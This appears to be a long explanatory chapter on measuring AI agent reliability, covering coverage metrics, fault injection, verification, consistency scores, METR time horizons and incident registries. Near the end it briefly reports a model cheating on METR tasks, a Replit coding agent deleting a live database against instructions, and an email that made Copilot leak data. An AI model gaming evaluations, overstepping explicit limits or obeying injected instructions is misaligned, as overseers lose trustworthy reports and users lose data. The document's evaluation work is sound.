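Testers of ordinary software use coverage measures to find the parts of a program they haven't tested. The simplest is statement coverage, the share of the program's instructions that at least one test has executed. Tests can't reveal a fault in an instruction they never run. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition can change a decision by itself. If a program pays a refund when the goods have arrived and thirty days have not passed, three tests are enough, one in which both conditions hold, one in which only the first holds, and one in which only the second holds.

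Statement coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because the network runs the same arithmetic on every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (the small units that make it up) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. A standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. DeepXplore then searched for altered inputs that activated more neurons and also made several networks disagree. When networks disagree, at least one is wrong, so nobody has to label the new pictures.

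Later measures are finer. *TensorFuzz* (2018) describes one that divides the range of values each neuron took during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reached. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates six measures, including a version of the aircraft rule.

Testing with higher coverage may not find more failures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examined 100 networks and found that improving coverage did not make them more robust. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier experiment and confirmed that coverage-guided searches were worse at finding defects than searches that calculate which small change to the input would most mislead the network.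 *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) was more favourable, finding that neuron coverage and measures that do not look at individual neurons can complement each other.

One likely reason for the weak results is that a neuron has no separate function to test. An instruction that calculates a refund is right or wrong by itself, but a neuron's effect depends on thousands of others, and activating each one once tests very few of their combinations. A tester might still use coverage to notice that a test set lacks variety, but high coverage is poor evidence that the network works.

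### Checking answers against each other

Coverage also doesn't help testers decide if an answer is right. Metamorphic testing checks a relation that must hold between the answers to two or more related inputs, so nobody needs to know the correct answer to any of them. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) surveys its use on language models, including work on invented facts, dialogue and agents. *LLMORPH* (2026), a tool for this kind of testing, implements 36 of the 191 relations its developers have collected.

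For the refund agent, one relation could be that a later return never gets a larger refund. The testers take a past request about a damaged kettle that cost 80 dollars and was returned on day 10. They copy it, change only the return date in the order database to day 40, and run both versions with the agent's memory cleared. If the agent pays 40 dollars for the early return and 60 for the late one, the testers know at least one payment is wrong without working out what the customer was owed. If it pays 80 dollars both times, the pair passes, even if the customer broke the kettle and was owed nothing.

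Randomness complicates the comparison. Suppose the agent pays this claim in full 90% of the time and refuses it 10% of the time, whatever the date. In 9% of pairs, it will refuse the early return and pay for the late one, even though the date has no effect. To find out whether the date matters, the testers have to run each version many times and compare the average refunds.

If 20 of 1,000 pairs break the relation, at least 20 of the 2,000 answers (1%) are wrong. This is a lower bound on the error rate for those requests, but the shop needs an upper bound. No number of satisfied pairs can provide one, because an agent that gave everyone a full refund would satisfy this relation every time.

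### Combinations and scenarios

Some failures appear only when several conditions coincide. Combinatorial testing covers every combination of two conditions, or three, without trying every combination of all of them. With three conditions that each have two values, there are eight combinations, but four tests include every pair of values:

| Test | Reason | Refund goes to | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
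| 1 | Damaged | Card | New |
| 2 | Damaged | Voucher | Regular |
| 3 | Lost | Card | Regular |
| 4 | Lost | Voucher | New |

The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. For ten conditions with three values each, 15 tests can cover every pair, while covering every combination takes 59,049. But these tests can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined, such as when a regular customer wants a voucher for a lost parcel. In an ordinary program, one test of a combination often stands for all others like it, because they follow the same path through the code. But a learned component needs many examples for each row of the table, because one photograph of rain at night is a poor substitute for all the others.

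A scenario catalogue lists situations that a system should handle, such as a child running out from behind a parked car. The National Academies want public data sets that are divided into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each, and they note that very few exist for safety-critical systems. They also want a component's risk to stay below the tolerable level across a range of scenario mixes. This is strict, because if the mix could shift entirely to one scenario, the component would have to meet the target on that scenario alone. Engineers can use a catalogue to estimate a failure rate if they know how common each scenario is and sample fairly within it; otherwise, the catalogue only records what the testers thought to try.

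### Fault injection

An agent also depends on databases, networks and other software that sometimes fail. In fault injection, testers cause such failures on purpose. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many of these failures are too rare or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the best-known version of fault injection, chaos engineering, to tools that Netflix used to disrupt its own production systems.

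In a paper of August 2026, Tan, Sun and colleagues described AgentChaos, a tool that intercepts the replies an agent receives from its language model and introduces faults. It has 65 configurations, which replace a reply with a server error, delay it, empty it, garble it or cut it to 30% of its length. They tested it on five agent systems with four models. On one set of programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the faults lowered the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by an average of 49 percentage points in a system that passes work along a fixed pipeline. The share fell by 18 to 24 points in three systems whose agents debate, converse or revise their work.

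The published figures only partly support the conclusions on the project's website that an agent's design determines its robustness and that the systems ranked in the same order with all four models. The pipeline was always the worst by far, but the order of the other three varied between models. The debating system lost more than the other two with Claude and less than either with GPT-5.2.

Truncated replies, which can look finished, caused the largest losses, and attempts to diagnose truncation from the agent's output were right only 4.3% of the time. Server errors and timeouts did less damage because the agents noticed them and tried again. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent configurations similarly passed about 92% of the tests in which a tool failed openly, but only about 48% of those in which it returned bad data. The refund agent might cope better with an order database that is down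 than with one that leaves out the last line of a record.

Injected faults, like tricky requests, are not a sample of real use. They help to estimate only the second factor in this product:

failure rate due to a fault = how often the fault occurs × chance of failure when it does

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tried to make the mix of faults realistic by classifying 57,240 discussions among developers of software tools for agents. Under that mix, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion parameters (adjustable values) kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion. But persistent faults are easier to report than passing ones, and the discussions show only which faults developers report most, not how many calls go wrong, so the first factor is still missing.

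Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how an agent's software handles interruptions by stopping actions at chosen points, such as after another system had made a change but before the agent's software had recorded it. Simple versions of the software repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials that involved a crash or a repeated request. The full version never did. It kept a permanent record of pending actions, gave each action a key so that the receiving system could recognise repeats, and, after a crash, checked with that system whether the action had happened. When Xu removed this check, there were still no repeats, but after each of the 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened.

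If such interruptions affected 1 refund in 10,000, the simple version would pay twice on about 5.9 requests in 100,000, nearly six times the shop's limit. For the full version, the 3/*n* bound gives at most a 1.5% chance of a double payment per interruption, or 0.15 in 100,000 requests. That bound is somewhat optimistic, because Xu's trials reused only 42 distinct actions. The protection also slowed the software to about a seventh of the simplest version's speed.

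### What a verifier proves

A formal verifier proves a statement about all the inputs in a region, not just the particular inputs that a test tries. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026), researchers most often study local robustness, which means that no input within a stated distance of a given picture changes the network's answer. The distance is often the largest change to any single colour value. Even if each colour value in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels may only stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of possible pictures has 1,466 digits, which is too many to test.

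The verifier instead pushes ranges of values through the network. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes

*y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂

and the next adds the two results. Both *y*₁ and *y*₂ lie between −2 and 2, so a simple calculation puts their sum between −4 and 4. The sum is really 2*x*₁, which stays between −2 and 2, but the calculation has lost the connection between *y*₁ and *y*₂. Its range leaves out no possible value, so it can never lead to a false proof. It is just too wide to prove some true statements, for example that the sum stays below 3.5.

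Better verifiers track such connections and also divide the problem into pieces. If the verifier handles negative and positive values of *x*₂ separately, the simple calculation gives −3 to 3 in both halves, which proves the statement. In a large network, the number of pieces can grow exponentially. The problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known method is fast in every case. A run therefore ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

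A proof covers only slight variations of one picture and doesn't give a failure rate for real use. A counterexample doesn't either, since it may be a picture that no camera would produce. Dong and colleagues argue that engineers usually need to know how common counterexamples are, which requires a statistical estimate.

### How large a network can be

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for networks that range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. "Solved" includes 1,182 counterexamples, so it proved the desired property in 1,982 cases, or 59%. Its results on individual benchmarks varied widely:

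| Network | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

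The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 cases let only a single pixel change, which leaves a small region to check. The vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, yet the winner left more than a third of their cases unsolved. That benchmark is deliberately hard because its designers removed the cases that a simple method could prove.

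Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. Some of these proofs may be wrong, because nobody knows the true answers for those cases and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Eight of the thirteen programs, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Verifiers have faults, as other software does, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

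The National Academies judged in 2025 that verification was orders of magnitude behind the vision models then in use. They also concluded that existing methods cannot feasibly scale to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which agents like the shop's are built. Later work has not overturned this. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to verify the next word chosen by GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019. At one small distance, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. With a narrower safety margin, it certified 54%, but some of those certificates were false.

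A faster verifier would not be enough. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 words and word fragments, which allows about 10⁴⁷ texts only ten fragments long. Engineers also need to define a set of inputs that share the same right answer, and the changes that matter in use are rarely small numerical changes to the input. The National Academies note that even for pictures, a change in the weather is not a small change to each pixel. They suggest training a second model to generate such changes and verifying the network against those. The competition includes a simple case with slanted handwritten digits. Several programs solved all 72 problems in that case, but the proofs cover only the slants that the second model can generate.

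*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a partial answer to the scaling problem, tested on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Its program takes one prompt and explores the possible replies, starting with the most probable. A fixed rule decides whether each complete reply is acceptable. If the program has found acceptable replies with a total probability of 70% and unacceptable ones with a total of 4%, the chance of an acceptable reply must be between 70% and 96%. Unlike an estimate from random samples, these bounds are certain, but their value depends on how well the rule judges replies.

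The method can prove that a model is unsafe more easily than it can prove that it is safe. To show that one request leads to harm less than once in 100,000 times, the program would have to find acceptable replies whose probabilities add up to more than 99.999%. If each reply has 100 fragments and the model never gives any fragment more than a 90% chance, the most likely reply has a probability of at most about 1 in 38,000. The program would then need to examine at least 37,000 replies, and probably far more, for that one request.

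### Verifying the parts that are small enough

Engineers could leave the large model unverified and verify only the small parts on which safety depends. The competition results support this approach for small learned controllers. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Engineers can therefore state a rule for a whole range of flight situations, rather than only for inputs close to one example. Some of these cases originally took days to check or never finished. Three programs have now solved all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The 47 counterexamples are also useful because they identify situations in which the controller breaks a rule.

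These proofs still depend on how engineers describe the world outside the controller. In the drone benchmark, a second small network models the drone's physics, and the proof covers the two networks together. A gust of wind or a worn motor could make the real drone move differently from the model, so engineers have to test for that separately.

The argument is stronger for ordinary software around a model. If engineers prove that the payment software never pays more than 100 dollars without approval, the proof holds whatever the agent proposes, even if the model or prompt changes or an attachment contains a hidden instruction. Smaller wrongful payments could still add up to a million dollars a day, so the shop can also limit refunds to one per order, allow them only to the original card, and cap the daily total. Each rule is only as reliable as the data and systems it depends on. Xu notes,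 for example, that a key for recognising repeated actions does not help if the receiving system does not use it.

Rules like these can prevent some harms entirely and limit the damage from others, but they can't detect a forged letter. The shop can only find out how often the model accepts forged letters by testing the model on a realistic sample of letters.

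## How steadily do AI agents perform from run to run?

Testing each letter once may not be enough, because the same agent can reject a forged letter on Monday and accept it on Tuesday. An average success rate hides this. Suppose one agent always resolves 90% of the shop's requests and never resolves the rest, while another has a 90% chance of resolving any request each time it tries. A benchmark that runs each request once would give both agents about 90%, but repeated runs give different results:

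| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five runs (pass@5) | 90% | 99.999% |
| Five successes in five runs (pass^5) | 90% | 59% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of the same task end the same way. If a request succeeds with probability *p*, its outcome consistency is

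(2*p* − 1)²

A request that the agent always completes or always fails scores 1, and one that it completes half the time scores 0. The agent's score is the average over all requests.

Both agents leave 1,000 requests a day unresolved, but the steady agent's failures are easier to deal with. The staff can reproduce them, look for what they have in common and send similar requests to a person. If the staff rerun 100 requests that the erratic agent failed, about 90 will succeed even if nothing has changed, so a repair that did nothing could easily look successful. A second attempt helps the erratic agent, as long as the first failure is detected.

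Thieves can also try again. If the agent accepts a certain forged letter one time in ten, a thief who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of being paid at least once. A test that submitted the letter only once would probably have ended in rejection.

### Why the same request can end differently

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable next word or word fragment, so a repeated request should get the same answer.

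In practice, a model's output may vary from run to run, for reasons that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 is 1, but (10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ is 0, because 10²⁰ + 1 is rounded to 10²⁰. The order can depend on how the chip schedules its work and on how many other requests the server is processing. The differences are tiny, but when two fragments of text are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

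An agent has many more opportunities to diverge, since each action affects what it sees next. If each of 20 steps has a 1% chance of going differently, 18% of runs will diverge. Web pages also change between runs, and tools time out. In a test, the simulated customer is often a language model too, so some of the variation may come from the customer. The shop therefore can't make its agent repeatable just by setting the temperature to zero. Users often can't set the temperature at all for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

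### How much agents vary

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) includes five runs of an agent based on a Claude Sonnet model on each of 87 tasks. The agent's average pass rate was 19.3%. It passed 24 tasks at least once (a pass@5 of 27.6%) and 12 tasks every time (a pass^5 of 13.8%). If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all five runs on only about one task in 3,700. The agent was therefore much closer to a steady agent, which passes the same tasks every time, than to an erratic one, which has the same chance of passing every task, although it sometimes failed half of the 24 tasks it could pass.

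The same study divides the variance of the scores into 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. About 22% of the variation in a single-run benchmark therefore depends on which run the testers happened to record. These two numbers also show how to spend a testing budget. With *T* tasks and *K* runs of each,

variance of the average score = 0.143 / *T* + 0.040 / (*T* × *K*)

With 500 runs, a tester could estimate the average with a standard error of 0.039 by running 100 tasks five times each, or 0.019 by running 500 tasks once each. More tasks give a better estimate for the same reason that the shop should write more scenarios rather than more versions of each, but the tester has to repeat tasks to measure consistency.

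Consistency scores can be unstable too. The agent's score varied from run to run on 25% of the 87 tasks, but on 46% of a 50-task subset in a separate set of runs with the same configuration. Either those 50 tasks were unusually unstable or the agent was less steady in the second set of runs.

Developers who show only their best run can give a very misleading impression. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent working on real AI research problems occasionally did well but beat the existing method on the main task in only 1 of 15 complete runs.

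The usual estimate of pass^*k* is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With 6 successes in 8 runs, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 36%. Testers should not simply raise the average success rate to the power *k*, because this overestimates pass^*k* on average. In this example, cubing the 75% success rate gives 42%.

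*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses two standard tests to check whether a change has made an agent steadier. McNemar's test counts only the tasks that began or stopped succeeding in every run. Suppose the shop changes its prompt and runs the same 200 requests five times before the change and five times after. Twenty requests begin to succeed in all five runs, and eight that used to do so no longer do. If the change had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.6% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also counts partial gains, such as a request that used to succeed in one run and now succeeds in two.

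### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran the broadest study of agents' steadiness. They took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and defined twelve metrics to measure them. The last column of the table below gives the range of scores for the 15 agents on the study's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

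| Dimension | Metric | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2*p* − 1)² | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Types of action | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each action occurs | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of edits needed to turn one run's actions into another's | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the average of standard deviation / mean for cost, time and so on | 0.68–0.81 |
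| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | The same, with changed data formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Wording | The same, with reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | 0.54–0.75 |
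| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where success is 1 and failure is 0 | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity when the agent broke a rule | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score as the measure of predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

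Rabanser and colleagues tested the agents on two benchmarks. τ-bench simulates airline customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. It succeeds if the database ends in the right state. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. GAIA consists of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The team used the 165 questions in its validation set.

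Each agent did every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reworded each task five ways in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. The researchers also renamed data fields, changed date formats and made tools fail. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the transcripts for broken rules.

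The models came out between early 2024 and May 2026. Accuracy rose considerably over this period, but Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements in overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents usually chose similar types of action from run to run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to solve a task. The tracker has no results for later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

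Even the most consistent agent on the dashboard, with a score of 0.87, got different results across five runs on roughly 14% to 20% of the tasks. This range follows from how tasks are scored. A task that succeeds in four of the five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04.

An earlier version of the formula gave a score of zero to every task whose five runs did not all have the same outcome. The range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *New Paper*, an article about the first draft, was in effect the share of tasks whose runs did. The corrected formula has a smaller flaw as a measure of the agent's underlying consistency. With five runs, chance adds 4*p*(1 − *p*)/5 to the expected score, so the erratic agent would average 0.71 instead of 0.64, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.20 instead of 0.

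### Does the agent know when it is likely to be wrong?

Agents can safely pass doubtful cases to a person only if their confidence differs between the cases they get right and the ones they get wrong. Calibration alone does not ensure this. An agent that succeeds on 90% of requests and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing, so its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which requests to check.

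Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, dropping most agents' least confident answers raised accuracy no more than dropping answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to identify their own failures.

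The best discrimination score on the dashboard is 0.75. If the refund agent had this score, on average a quarter of its successful requests would have lower confidence than a given failed one. To catch a typical failure, the staff might have to read the 2,500 requests with the lowest confidence each day.

Agents' reports of their confidence may also depend on how the tester asks. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of research drafts, raised this objection and wanted more direct measures of uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues reply that companies do not give ordinary users the internal values that such measures need. The shop would face the same restriction, so self-reported confidence is a reasonable thing to test, even if it is not the best signal in the model.

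### How far the results go

The reassuring scores for robustness to faults come from a mild test. The published procedure introduces a fault into 20% of tool calls, then makes up to three attempts to recover, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail 10.5% of the time, so if the software follows that procedure, the agent sees a fault in about 2% of its calls. Most of these faults are timeouts and explicit errors, and only 5% are truncated replies, the most damaging fault in the AgentChaos tests.

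The samples are also small. With 26 tasks, an outcome consistency score has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so a difference of 0.1 between two models on τ-bench could easily be due to chance. The safety results come from far too few runs to test the shop's limit. If an agent broke no rules in 130 runs (26 tasks, five times each), the upper confidence bound on its violation rate would still be 2.3%, even if all the runs were independent. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which are relevant to the shop, but the study relied on GPT-4o to find them, and GPT-4o makes mistakes too.

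Rabanser and colleagues tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its steps. A scaffold with better retries or more checks could change the results. They also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers by three routes, including copies on the web, and blocked these routes for the final version.

Combining the metrics is also difficult. The PREreview reviewer notes that equal weights suit some uses and not others, and that correlated metrics could count the same property twice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses similar metrics but keeps them separate, and says testers should set a minimum for each before they start. That would suit the shop better, since steady costs don't make up for paying thieves.

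The conclusion that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale used to compare them. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, but reliability rises by only about 0.026 for every 10 percentage points of accuracy. One reason is that many robustness scores were already close to 1 and had little room to improve. The gap between the two gains looks smaller when they are measured as reductions in the remaining shortfall. From the lowest-ranked agent to the highest, the share of failed tasks falls by a factor of 3.3, from 83% to 25%, and the distance between the reliability score and 1 falls by a factor of 2.4, from 0.31 to 0.13.

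Some of the correlation is built into the formulas. Rabanser and colleagues intended their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but the Brier score depends on it. An agent that always reports its true average success rate gets 0.81 if that rate is 75%, and 0.95 if it is 95%. Consistency depends on accuracy differently, because an agent can fail consistently. The least accurate agent on the dashboard solved 17% of its tasks but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, behind only the four most accurate agents.

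### Would a more capable agent make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues disagree with people who argue that developers only need to make agents more capable. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but consider current agents too far from perfect accuracy for the argument to apply. In their article about the study, they estimate that for high-stakes autonomous work, reliability stops being a separate issue between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. The most accurate agent on the dashboard solved 80% of its tasks.

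The objection is strongest for narrow, easy work. If the refund agent resolved 99.9% of requests, the staff could handle the other ten a day whether or not they were the same ten each time. But accuracy on ordinary requests is little guide to harmful actions that occur at a rate of 1 in 100,000, and high consistency is not always good where such actions are concerned. An agent that always pays when it is told a certain story is perfectly consistent, and a thief who learns the story can use it every time. The shop needs to know how often harm occurs and whether someone can repeat it at will.

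Rabanser and colleagues also concede that reliability is not necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If their trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They do not expect this, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before.

### Reliability over long tasks

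Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the length of task at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

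The simplest way to extend this to higher success rates is to assume a constant hazard, which means that the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of the task. Success then declines like a radioactive substance with a half-life. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* the length of the task,

P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks of that length, would have a 99% horizon of only about 7 minutes (8 hours × log₂(1/0.99)).

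The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed this model as a starting point, but Ord abandoned it in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in February 2026, after an analysis by Hamilton (2026). Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change over the course of a task:

P(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and a value of 0.37 for humans. Ord puts the typical model at about 0.6. For the same 8-hour horizon, the formula gives very different results:

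| *k* | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 2 h 35 min | 7 min | 25% |
| 0.9 | 2 h 16 min | 4 min | 27% |
| 0.6 | 1 h 13 min | 25 seconds | 35% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 22 min | 0.3 seconds | 41% |

A falling hazard makes the agent better at very long tasks and worse at short ones. The last 99% horizon is obviously unrealistic, which suggests the formula is unreliable so far from the data.

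METR's own results also contradict a constant hazard. Its March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours and implies an 80% horizon of only a little over 1 hour, whereas a constant hazard would make the 80% horizon 3.9 hours. Other reasonable curves at most double METR's 80% figure, which would still leave it well short of 3.9 hours.

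Some of the discrepancy comes from surprising failures on easy tasks. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 80% horizon almost doubled. Although this change only improved the model's record, it made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

There isn't yet enough data to tell which curve is right. METR normally fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped in the logarithm of task length, and Hamilton found it fits about as well as the Weibull curve. The two nearly match for success rates between 20% and 80%, but at 99%, according to Ord, the Weibull horizon is one twentieth as long as the logistic one. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart by how often agents fail easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR's collection has about 230. METR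 does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

A falling hazard also doesn't prove that agents become safer as they work. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of failing in each hour on half of its tasks, and a 1% chance on the other half. At the start, the average hazard is 10.5% an hour. After ten hours, the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, so the average hazard for the remaining tasks is about 3%, even though the hazard on each task hasn't changed.

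In METR's data, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate at a given length reflects both differences between tasks and variation between runs, and the horizon doesn't separate them.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a problem for any model that assumes every extra minute adds risk in a regular way.

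The horizon also depends on what counts as failure. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated on its tasks. METR got a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated the results, treating human completion times as uncertain. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The title of METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capabilities as improving rapidly and becoming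 harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on press coverage of the update, reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have. Ord's observation that *k* has barely changed as models improved also supports this, since all horizons grow by the same factor if *k* stays constant. If *k* is 0.6, the 99% horizon must grow about 1,160-fold to reach today's 50% horizon. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take about three years. With a constant hazard, it would take less than two.

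The choice of curve greatly changes how many failures the shop should expect. Suppose a refund request takes a clerk five minutes and the agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The agent would fail on 0.14% of requests, or about 14 a day, with a constant hazard, and on 1.7%, or about 170 a day, with a *k* of 0.6. Both figures may be wrong, because refunds are different from METR's software tasks. The shop could distinguish between the two rates by testing the agent on a few hundred of its own requests.

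## What do records of real use show about failure rates?

Once the agent is in use, the shop can count failures with real customers and real thieves instead of simulating them. The most detailed public records come from driverless cars, because American regulators require their operators to report crashes, and some operators also publish their mileage. For AI agents, there are many reports of failures but hardly any public figures on how much the agents are used.

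### Counts without exposure

*Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis tripled in Los Angeles as the fleet grew, while crashes per mile fell. Someone who saw only the count could conclude that the cars were getting worse.

Most public collections of AI failures contain only counts. The AI Incident Database, which gathers news reports, held 126 cases in 2021. Hong and colleagues reviewed them and linked 72 to reliability, and 29 of those 72 (40%) involved deaths or injuries. This share doesn't apply to AI failures in general, because the news is much more likely to cover a car that kills a pedestrian than one that stops for no reason.

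Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of incidents and security flaws, most of which involve AI agents. In one, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. In another, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but no customer is known to have suffered. Kumar and colleagues separate real harm from demonstrations like this one:

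| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that someone reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
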